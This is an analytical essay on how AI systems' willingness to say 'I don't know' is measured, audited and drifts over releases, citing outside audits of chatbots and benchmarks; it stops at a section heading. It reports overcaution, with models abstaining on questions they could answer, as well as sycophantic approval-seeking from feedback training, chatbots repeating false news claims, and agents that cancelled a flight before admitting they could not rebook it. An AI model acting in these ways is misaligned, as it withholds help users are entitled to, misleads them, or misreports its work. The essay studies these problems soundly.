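A developer who can't measure confidence can still separate a system's judgment from its willingness to answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, does this with two numbers. Let H be the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains, F the share of answerable ones on which it abstains, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

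d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

A higher d′ means the system better distinguishes the two kinds of question. A higher c means it needs stronger evidence that a question is unanswerable before it abstains. Suppose a system abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones. Its d′ is 1.7 and its c is 0. If a later version abstains on 69% and 12%, d′ is still 1.7 but c is 0.34. The later version answers more of the unanswerable questions, even though it is no worse at distinguishing them from answerable ones.

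The table shows how these numbers differ between some of the models in Liu and colleagues' test.

| Models compared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 1.27 → 1.32 | 0.49 → 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 1.37 → 1.78 | 0.13 → 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Opus 4.7 | 1.63 → 1.73 | 0.29 → 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → 3.1 Pro | 1.49 → 2.06 | 0.85 → 0.56 |

Two of the later models were more inclined to act and two were less inclined. DeepSeek's change looks most like a shift in the threshold, because its d′ barely changed while its c rose by more than chance would explain. Liu and colleagues note that training that rewards action could produce this pattern, but the test can't show whether it did, or whether user feedback was involved.

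*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in decisions about whether to use a tool. Of two same-sized releases of Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, one was too reluctant to approve an action and the other too willing. The researchers also adjusted the internal activity of four models to favour acting, then trained the original models to copy the adjusted versions. This training made the models more willing to act but did not significantly change their ability to tell good actions from bad ones. Accuracy rose in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too permissive, so a developer who watched only accuracy could at first see a lower threshold as an improvement.

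*Represented but misread* (2026) found that manipulations that should change only a model's bias toward one response also changed d′ by 0.14 on average. The change was distinguishable from zero in 28 of 72 comparisons. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a system's knowledge or judgment has changed.

### Separating knowledge from erosion

Suppose the reference version abstains on 20% of a probe set and the new version on 14%. To find how much of the fall comes from the threshold, the developer applies the reference version's abstention curve to the new version's confidence on each question. If this gives an abstention rate of 17%, 3 percentage points of the fall come from changes in confidence and the other 3 from the change in threshold.

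| Confidence from | Abstention curve from | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | Reference version | 20% |
| New version | Reference version | 17% |
| New version | New version | 14% |

The drop from 20% to 17% comes from added knowledge, and the further drop to 14% from a lower threshold. The further drop is erosion if nobody decided to lower the threshold.

The split can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose combining the reference version's confidence with the new curve gives 16%. Calculated in that order, the lower threshold accounts for 4 points and added knowledge for 2. The developer can report both results or average them, and should use the same method in every audit.

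The erosion can also be measured as a loss in score. In a probe set of 10,000 questions, 3 percentage points is 300 questions that the system would have declined under the old curve. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, a system that gets 65% of them right averages 0.65 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4 points per answer. Answering all 300 therefore scores 120 points lower than abstaining.

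### Detecting a series of small drops

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 fresh probe questions for each release and the system abstains on 20% of them. The standard error of the abstention rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. The difference between two releases has a standard error of about 0.57 points, so a one-point drop is 1.8 standard errors. Many developers would dismiss that as noise, and could dismiss the next drop for the same reason.

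The developer tracks this evidence with a running sum. After each release, the developer subtracts the measured rate from the original 20%, subtracts another 0.5 points to allow for noise, and adds the result to the sum. If the sum would fall below 0, the developer resets it to 0. An alarm goes off when the sum reaches 4 points.

| Release | Abstention rate | Shortfall from 20% | After allowance | Running sum |
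|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 17% | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds at the third release, although no single step was clearly distinguishable from noise. Smaller steps take longer to detect; if the rate falls by 0.2 points per release, the alarm sounds at the ninth, when the rate is 18.2%. A lasting shortfall of less than 0.5 points never triggers the alarm, so the 0.5-point allowance acts as a non-inferiority margin measured from the original version.

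Sampling noise in later releases will almost never cause a false alarm, because the 4-point threshold is ten standard errors. An error in the original measurement is a bigger risk because it affects every comparison. If the true original rate was 19.2% and the developer measured 20%, the sum would grow by 0.3 points per release and the alarm would sound at the fourteenth release even without drift. Measuring the reference version on 100,000 questions would cut its standard error to 0.13 points.

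Running the reference version on each new batch of questions is better still, because a harder batch then affects both versions. Suppose that, of the 10,000 questions, the new version answers 200 that the reference version doesn't, and the reference version answers 100 that the new version doesn't. Abstention has then fallen by a net one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.17 points, so the drop is about six standard errors. Comparing the versions on the same questions helps less if they answer partly at random, because they then disagree on more questions by chance.

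Added knowledge could also produce the drops in the table, so before adding each shortfall to the sum, the developer should use the decomposition above to remove the part due to knowledge. In the earlier example, a fall from 20% to 14% would add 2.5 to the sum (3 points of erosion minus the 0.5-point allowance) instead of 5.5.

### Abstention that depends on the wording

An audit can detect a change that has nothing to do with the threshold. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on logic questions whose answer was either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, because the models used that word as a placeholder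 for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked the models the questions they had declined. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models were biased toward abstaining and could have answered. But whether abstaining was a mistake depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At 66% accuracy, answering is worthwhile only if that penalty is less than about 1.9 points, so a system with a 75% threshold should have declined most of these questions.

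Training can make a model more likely to choose an "unknown" option when one is offered. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, trained a small open model on data that included examples of abstaining on multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, the retrained models chose "Cannot be determined" on 63–95% of science questions that all had answers, compared with 14% before training. Most answered about as accurately as before when that option wasn't available. An audit that includes an "unknown" option could therefore show growing caution in a system that hardly ever says "I don't know" to users, who don't give it a list of options.

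Small changes to the system prompt can also have large effects. Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling agents they could ask a question or decline if something was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash then declined 65.5% of the tasks it should have declined, up from 44.0%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already fairly cautious, completed only 65.9% of the tasks it should have completed, down from 76.1%. Auditors should therefore test the complete product with its current system prompt, then repeat the test with the old prompt to see whether the model or the prompt caused a change.

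Earlier messages in a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models questions with background text that didn't contain the answer. The abstention rate of Google's Gemma fell by 31.9 points when the conversation included an earlier, confident wrong answer from the assistant. The abstention rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points when a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, though part of the rise may have been refusals to confirm the claim. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

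Developers can ask every probe question in several wordings, with and without an earlier conversation, and report the results separately. The wordings have to stay the same across versions. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to abstain below 100% confidence, only 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction produced abstention rates above 80%. A developer who changed the paraphrase between audits could mistake the effect of the wording for drift.

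### Leaked probes

If probe questions get into the training data, a system can learn when to abstain on them while its threshold drops on all other questions. This can happen even if the question file is kept secure. If auditors ask the questions through the public product, for example, the conversations may end up in the developer's training data. Developers can also overfit to the probes without a leak if they repeatedly choose between candidate versions by their scores on the same questions.

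The developer can check for leaks by writing new questions and testing the reference and latest versions on both old and new ones. Suppose the reference version abstains on 20% of both sets, but the latest version abstains on 20% of the old questions and 15% of the new ones. The old questions then no longer represent other questions, and the developer should retire them. Liu and colleagues designed software that automatically generates new pairs of tasks for this reason. Three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94–98% of them well designed. Feng and colleagues' error guarantees also depend on testing each update on data collected after the company proposed it.

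### Graders that miscount hedges

A human or automated grader has to decide whether each reply is an answer or an abstention, which is difficult when the reply hedges. In *MARO* (2026), a test of question answering over Korean policy reports, one system usually responded to unanswerable questions by saying the evidence was missing and then giving a nearby figure, such as the value for another year. A grader that looks for admissions of uncertainty would count this as an abstention, although the user still gets a potentially misleading number.

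A grader that counts hedged answers as abstentions can hide erosion completely. Suppose true abstention falls from 20% to 16% while hedged answers rise from 5% to 9%. The measured abstention rate would be 25% both times.

Agents create a similar problem when they act before saying they can't complete a task. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a flight and only then reported that they couldn't rebook it. A grader that reads only the final message might count this as abstaining, so the researchers also checked which actions the agents had taken.

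Audits should count technical failures separately from abstentions. When Pagadala and colleagues tested the model Qwen3.5 without any background text, it abstained in 2.0% of its replies and failed to produce a usable reply in another 11.0%, mostly because it ran out of space. Counting those failures as abstentions would have raised its abstention rate to 13.0%, more than six times the actual rate. In another part of the study, the scoring program rejected 23 of Nemotron's replies because the model had put its answer line in bold. If an update only changed a model's formatting to something the scoring program couldn't read, an audit that counted unreadable replies as abstentions would wrongly show an increase in caution.

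Programs that read a model's replies can also record answers the model never gave. Rath found that a common rule for reading multiple-choice replies, which takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the text, would have affected up to 91% of the recorded answers from the worst-affected models. Almost all of those answers would have been recorded as A.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, with a further label for when the grader is unsure. It averages three grades from the same AI model for each reply. This reduces random errors, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove shared errors. If the grader marks a hedged guess as "not attempted" all three times, averaging won't correct it. People therefore need to check a sample of graded replies from every release, including plenty of hedged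 ones, because a grader that was accurate on the old version's style may misgrade the new version's.

### Averages that hide a change

A system's overall abstention rate can stay the same while the questions it declines to answer change. Rath simulated this by moving 5% of a model's abstentions to other questions without changing the total. Two overall scores flagged the change in only 10–13% of runs, while two measures that compared individual questions flagged it in at least 95%.

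A model that answers partly at random won't always abstain on the same questions, so question-by-question comparisons need to correct for randomness. Rath ran each original model twice, changing only the random seed. In the least consistent model, 27% of the abstentions in one run became answers based on stereotypes in the other, compared with fewer than 1% in the two most consistent models. The developer can run the reference version twice in the same way and treat only changes larger than the difference between those runs as evidence of drift.

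A fall in abstention in one subject is especially easy to miss. Suppose 500 of 10,000 probe questions are about medicine, and abstention on them falls from 40% to 20%. The overall rate falls by only one percentage point, and may not fall if the system also becomes slightly more cautious about films and sport. But the drop within medicine is about seven standard errors, so a single comparison would detect it.

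Separate running sums for each subject would catch smaller drops, but with less precision. If the developer divides the 10,000 questions equally among 20 subjects, the noise in each is about 4.5 times as large as in the whole set. The allowance and the alarm level have to rise in proportion, to about 2.2 and 18 points. A lasting 3-point fall in one subject would then take more than 20 releases to set off the alarm. The developer can shorten the delay for the subjects where it matters most, such as drug doses, by including more questions on them. It can then calculate the overall rate by weighting each subject's results by how often users ask about that subject.

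## What outside tests of chatbots show, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders such as journalists, doctors and testing companies can run only part of an audit like this. They can ask a chatbot questions and count how often it declines to answer, but they can't see its confidence or how its developer trained it, so they measure abstention rates, or something close to them, rather than thresholds.

### False claims in the news

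NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, began testing leading chatbots on false news claims in July 2024. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. A test of ten chatbots produces 300 replies. Analysts classify each reply as a debunk, a repeated falsehood or a non-response, such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question."

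NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. The table also includes three audits from the months between. Its last column, calculated from the others, excludes non-responses, so it corresponds to selective risk.

| Audit | Non-responses | Falsehoods | Debunks | Falsehoods among answers |
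|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11.5% | 28.5% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 35% |

Non-responses fell in every row, but errors went up and down. Errors were highest in December 2024, when the chatbots still declined to answer more than a fifth of the prompts. Between July and August 2025, falsehoods rose by 15 points and non-responses fell by 5, so the drop in non-responses can explain at most a third of the rise.

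Each audit tests different claims, and some months are harder than others. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, link the June errors to breaking news such as the Israel–Iran war. Six of the 11 chatbots in that audit repeated a false claim, also published by established newspapers, that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that fewer fast-moving stories were one reason for July's better result.

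Each audit tests only ten claims, so one or two difficult ones can shift the total considerably. If the share of chatbots that repeat a claim varies across claims with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error is about 6 points for one audit and 9 for the difference between two. The 17-point rise in falsehoods over the year would then be less than two standard errors. The fall in non-responses is larger and much steadier, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

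NewsGuard's "fail rate" adds non-responses to falsehoods. It fell from 49% to 35% over the year, so the chatbots improved by that measure, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release. Treating a non-response as a failure sets the penalty L for a wrong answer at 0, as most benchmarks do. With any other penalty, the result depends on how the chatbots handled prompts they would once have declined. Over the year, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while falsehoods rose by 17 and debunks by 14. If the claims were equally hard and nothing else changed, the chatbots answered about 45% of these prompts correctly, so answering them was worthwhile only if L was below about 0.8.

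NewsGuard's non-responses include both abstentions, such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment," and refusals to discuss sensitive topics. A third of the prompts are designed to produce misinformation, and declining one of those is a safety refusal. If a chatbot repeats a false claim but warns the user to be cautious, NewsGuard counts the reply as a falsehood.

### Why the non-responses disappeared

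NewsGuard attributes its results to web search and doesn't mention user feedback. A chatbot that can search has less reason to say its training data are out of date, but it may rely on an unreliable site. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers gave chatbots access to the web and also updated them to respond to more prompts. A developer could make either change without the other.

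Even if search is the whole explanation, inflated confidence may have lowered the chatbots' actual threshold for saying "I don't know". NewsGuard's July report describes chatbots that seemed to treat a claim as reliable because it was repeated often, so finding the same false story on five sites could make them more confident in it.

Perplexity is an exception to the simple account in which abstentions turned into errors. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. It had no non-responses in August 2024, so all its new errors replaced debunks. Perplexity was also built around web search from the beginning, so harder claims, worse sources or changes in the product are likelier causes.

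The average of 0% means that all ten chatbots stopped declining to answer, although their developers train them differently, so one company's feedback loop can't explain the change. Competition might, since a chatbot that declines looks worse beside one that answers. NewsGuard, which sells testing to AI companies, describes developers in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* as unwilling to settle for "an incomplete product" that avoids news questions. User reactions could have influenced the developers' decisions, but the audits contain no data on those reactions.

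### Later tests of news claims

NewsGuard now audits chatbots quarterly. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28% of the time. The public summaries of the January and May 2026 audits don't give a figure for non-responses.

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which reports a test it ran with NewsGuard. Researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and put them to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, compared with 65% in August 2025, but the two figures are hard to compare because NPR left out the requests designed to produce misinformation. NPR also sorted replies into debunks, failures and a muddled category between them, with no separate category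 for declining to answer, so the test can't show whether the chatbots had started declining again.

NPR's results for search engines come closer to measuring abstention, because a search engine can show its usual links without an AI summary. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Microsoft's Bing for fewer than half, but most of the summaries Bing did show still failed to debunk the false story. After NPR sent Microsoft these failures, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. In this case, complaints about errors led to more abstention, but only on questions NPR had checked.

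Voice assistants also differed widely in an audit. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked three of them to read out false claims. Gemini Live did so 50% of the time and ChatGPT Voice 45%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined. Because the audit asked for falsehoods, declining was closer to a safety refusal than to an admission of uncertainty.

### News questions from public broadcasters

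The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants with ordinary news questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" In the first round, in December 2024, the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In the second, in May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions in the second round, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the first.

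Almost all of the fall came from Gemini, which accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none when the BBC repeated its part of the test. The only refusal in the repeat came from Copilot. The other three assistants together refused one question in each round, so the figures are poor evidence of a trend across the industry.

Gemini also became more accurate as it stopped refusing. BBC journalists found significant accuracy problems in 46% of its replies in the first round and 25% in the second, the largest improvement of the four chatbots. This looks more like better knowledge or tools than a lower threshold. In the first round, 25 replies to the BBC, mostly from Gemini, had no direct link to a source, compared with only one in the second. A change of policy on political questions could also have ended the refusals.

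The comparison has other weaknesses. The BBC used paid or enterprise versions of three of the four assistants in the first round, but free versions of all four in the second. It evaluated only 362 replies in the first round and 237 in the second. The published counts also don't separate refusals due to uncertainty from those due to the topic of the question.

Even so, a refusal rate of 0.5% is low for questions on which the assistants often failed. Across the 22 broadcasters, 20% of replies had significant accuracy problems. "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" was among the worst questions, and 47% of replies to it had significant problems other than sourcing. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

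A toolkit that the EBU published with the study lists both an over-confident tone and refusal to answer legitimate news questions as faults. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there appears to be no 2026 round yet.

### Medical disclaimers

A third series covers warnings attached to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 questions that patients search for online, asking each question three times. The share of replies with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the model from 2022, 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

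A model that adds a disclaimer saying it isn't a medical professional still answers the question, so it isn't abstaining. The disclaimer isn't quite a hedge either. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, added one to 80.7% of its replies about mental health but to 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. It is very unlikely to have been that much more confident about drugs, so its disclaimers probably depended more on the topic than on its confidence. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which models may have kept giving.

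The yearly averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2024 figure is an average of nine models, and one of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its replies. The other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most models had nearly stopped using disclaimers by then.

The researchers also tested models on medical images. The OpenAI models in that test resemble successive versions of a single product, and the table shows how often each one gave a disclaimer when asked to interpret a mammogram.

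| Version | Disclaimer rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0% |

Sharma and colleagues ran all the versions on the same images in early 2025, so different questions can't explain this fall. They used the interface that developers build on, so changes to ChatGPT's own system prompt are also an unlikely cause. Better knowledge could explain it, since models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be more accurate, so anything else that changed over time would produce a similar correlation.

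Results from Google's models suggest that developers may treat different kinds of request separately. Between Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, the disclaimer rate fell from 57.2% to 2.1% on written questions but rose from 54.1% to 68.8% on chest X-rays. A policy for medical images would explain this better than a general dislike of caveats among users, which would probably have lowered both rates, but nothing published confirms that Google had such a policy.

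User feedback remains a plausible cause of the decline in the written answers. In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, answers with a caveat about the model's limits lost more often than they won. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that models' answers may favor fluency and engagement, but they concede they can't trace the decline to particular design changes.

### Models that began to abstain more

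Tests of hard factual questions also show several clear shifts toward saying "I don't know." In the SimpleQA comparison mentioned earlier, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, according to Kalai and colleagues. GPT-5-mini, released a few months later, made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Both models were asked the same questions, and a loss of knowledge can't explain the extra abstentions. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so it had been withholding some right answers. This is good evidence that the threshold rose. GPT-5-mini's developer, OpenAI, had withdrawn an over-agreeable GPT-4o update that spring, so training on user reactions in one product didn't prevent more abstention in another model. The comparison doesn't show what caused the rise.

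A larger series comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining scores 0, so a model does best by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The total runs from −100 to 100. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

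A model's score, accuracy and hallucination rate are linked, so any two of them give its approximate abstention rate. The table shows the results of this calculation. The fourth column includes a few partly right answers, and rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% |
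| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised test) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (revised test) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Google's models changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate as 88%, no better than its predecessor's. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point drop in the next version. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined about 18 more questions in every 100 but got only one fewer right. A higher threshold for answering would probably have reduced the number of right answers by more if nothing else had changed, so the model must also have gained knowledge or become better at recognising what it didn't know.

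Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on the new set of 3,000 questions, with a score of 54. Fable 5.1 was right more often but scored 46 because it guessed more. Based on the figures in the table, Fable 5.1 would outscore Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

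The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models also fell, from roughly 80% for GPT-5 at the test's launch to 60% or less for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The second figure is inferred from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, which listed GPT-6 Astra with a score of 44 on the original questions. Its accuracy was at most about 65%, because the three most accurate entries were all Claude models and the third scored 65%.

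Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction, with the abstention rate falling from about 33% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 10% for Fable 5. Most of the drop probably reflects added knowledge, since right answers rose from 36% to 65% and the error rate among answered questions fell from 46% to 28%. But Opus 4.1 declined about half of the questions it didn't get right, and Fable 5 declined less than a third of them, so the threshold may have dropped as well. The two models belong to different product lines, however, and Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that safety filters passed 9% of Fable 5's questions to Opus 4.8.

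A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model has good judgment, because a model can get close to zero by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September page, at 1%.

New search tools can't explain these changes, because models take the test without looking anything up. Commercial pressure might, since the test now counts towards a widely watched ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's overall Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucinations 5%. For a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on 100 questions, replacing one abstention with a right answer would add 0.044 points to the index, and replacing it with a wrong answer would subtract 0.111. Answering would therefore raise the model's expected index score only when the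 answer is at least 71% likely to be right.

This incentive may affect models' answers to short factual questions more than their conversations with ordinary users. A model could learn to abstain on questions that look like a quiz but still guess when someone asks for advice.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Some of the missing evidence is simple to collect, at least for anyone with access to the old versions.

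| Series | Explanations still open | Data that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Search, harder claims, policy, competition, user feedback | The August 2024 claims put to old and new versions, with search on and off |
| BBC and EBU | Better tools, policy, different versions | The 13 refused questions put to each version, and the dates of any changes to Gemini's rules on news |
| Medical disclaimers | Knowledge, policy, user feedback | Developers' instructions about disclaimers at each release, and reward-model scores for the same answer with and without one |
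| SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience | Better judgment, a deliberate rise in the threshold, pressure from rankings | Each version's forced answers to the questions it declined |

Forced answers would also allow the statistical split between knowledge and threshold described in the previous section.

Commercial pressure and user feedback are harder to tell apart, because companies often act on feedback for commercial reasons. If managers saw that "I don't know" drove users away and chose a version that answers more, the company should have a record of that decision, whereas a reward based on thumbs-ups could lower the threshold without leaving such a record.

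A developer could measure that effect by comparing versions trained with and without user reactions, as suggested earlier, using the same questions, tools and system prompt. If the version trained with user reactions abstained on 14% of the questions and the other on 18%, the feedback would account for 4 percentage points of any fall in abstention, apart from random differences between training runs. Repeating the comparison over several updates would show whether the differences add up.

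## Deciding who controls the threshold

If an audit shows that feedback is lowering the threshold, someone needs the authority to raise it again, because feedback will continue to determine the threshold if no one sets it. That authority could belong to the model's developer, the business that deploys the model, the individual user, or a regulator or professional body.

| Controller | Information about the cost of errors | Gain from more answers | Who bears the harm | How to enforce the choice |
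|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Error rates across many uses, but little about any one user | More use | Mostly users and the people they advise | Training, a cut-off in the code, release tests |
| Deploying business | Its subject, its customers and past complaints | Lower staff costs, more sales | Customers, and the business if it has to put mistakes right | System prompt, external cut-off, contract with the developer |
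| User | What the answer is for | An immediate answer | The user and third parties | A setting or a request in the chat |
| Regulator or professional body | Reported harm across many products | Usually none | Patients, clients and the public | Approval, inspection, professional rules |
| Feedback loop | Only the errors that users notice and react to | A higher training reward | Users and third parties | Automatic, through training |

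### The user

Users know what they want an answer for. Suppose two people ask what year a bridge opened. Someone at a pub quiz may be glad of a guess, because a wrong answer might do half as much harm as a right one does good, which gives a threshold of 33%. For an engineer writing an inspection report, a wrong answer might do 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, which gives a threshold of 95%. No single default suits both users.

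OpenAI gives users considerable control in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The document ranks instructions in five levels: Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. No instruction in a conversation can override a Root rule, while context alone can override a Guideline. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI wants to put as many rules as possible at the Guideline level to give users freedom and avoid paternalism.

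The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Training on thumbs-ups risks teaching a model to seek approval. If users can't change the threshold, the model may be deciding for them whether they want a guess. Letting users choose between "I don't know" and a guess avoids both problems.

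The main objection to letting users choose the threshold in a settings menu is that they can't account for errors they never notice, which is also a problem with thumbs-up ratings. A user who chose a threshold from experience would therefore set it too low.

Users may also ignore harm to others. Suppose a carer asks about a relative's medicine, and a wrong answer does 1 point of harm to the carer and 2 to the relative. The threshold is 50% if only the harm to the carer counts, but 75% if the harm to both counts.

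### The business that deploys the model

A business that runs an assistant for one purpose often knows better than its users which errors are expensive. A bank, for example, has records of the mistakes that led to refunds. The business also knows what happens after the assistant says "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining earns 0. The assistant should then answer only when it is at least 75% confident. If declined questions instead go to staff, whose slower answers are worth 0.6 points to the customer, the threshold should rise to 90%.

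But the bank pays for the member of staff. If that costs the equivalent of 0.8 points and the bank subtracts it, abstaining is worth −0.2 and the threshold falls to 70%. Domain knowledge doesn't remove the temptation to save money on staff, especially if customers bear most of the harm from errors.

The business also needs a way to enforce its choice. OpenAI ranks instructions from businesses that build on its models, which it calls "developers", above users' instructions. If a pharmacy tells the model never to guess at doses, the model should still decline when a customer asks for a guess. But Moon's results suggest that stating the threshold as a percentage in the prompt may have little effect, so a cut-off applied outside the model is safer.

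Even that may not hold if the model changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant's response style that applied to both ChatGPT and the API, the interface businesses use to build on the model. After such an update, a business's assistant could behave differently even if the business had changed nothing. The business would need to test each new version, or have a contract that lets it keep the old one until it has finished testing.

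### The developer and commercial pressure

The developer can measure thresholds more easily than anyone else because it has the model's old versions, training data and probabilities. It also has a strong reason to keep users happy.

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in 2025 that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users would quickly abandon it. Xing thought caution was worth its extra cost where errors have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, but saw little reason for companies to pay for it in consumer chatbots.

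One reply is that a cautious chatbot would decline far less often than that. People also ask chatbots to draft letters and rewrite code, and many of their factual questions are easy. If a tenth of all requests were hard factual questions and the system declined 30% of those, users would see "I don't know" 3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions on SimpleQA, but that test is full of obscure facts.

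Developers have also released more cautious models by choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that a version of GPT-5 mini was designed to admit uncertainty much more often than o4-mini. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment rated an AI that sometimes declined to answer almost as highly overall as one that never did.

None of this disproves Xing's prediction, because no experiment has given a consumer chatbot a 30% abstention rate and counted the users who left. Some evidence also supports milder versions of it. Refusals made users less likely to continue a conversation in about half of the cases Kireyev could measure precisely. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes directly reflected user feedback. The update shows that user feedback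 can lead a company to cut caveats on purpose, though it may not have lowered the threshold, since OpenAI says it also made answers more accurate.

### An outside floor

If Xing is right, a company that raises its threshold alone loses users to competitors that guess. A minimum threshold for all companies would remove that disadvantage, which is the main argument for giving a regulator or professional body some control. A professional body could also set the minimum by topic; pharmacists, for example, know which dosing errors are dangerous.

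An outside body may set the minimum threshold too high, though, because it hears about patients who followed a wrong answer but seldom about the many more who didn't get a right one. It is also likely to react slowly when a better model makes old limits unnecessary. And competition can discourage guessing, because developers also compete on rankings such as AA-Omniscience that penalize wrong answers.

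### Leaving it to the feedback loop

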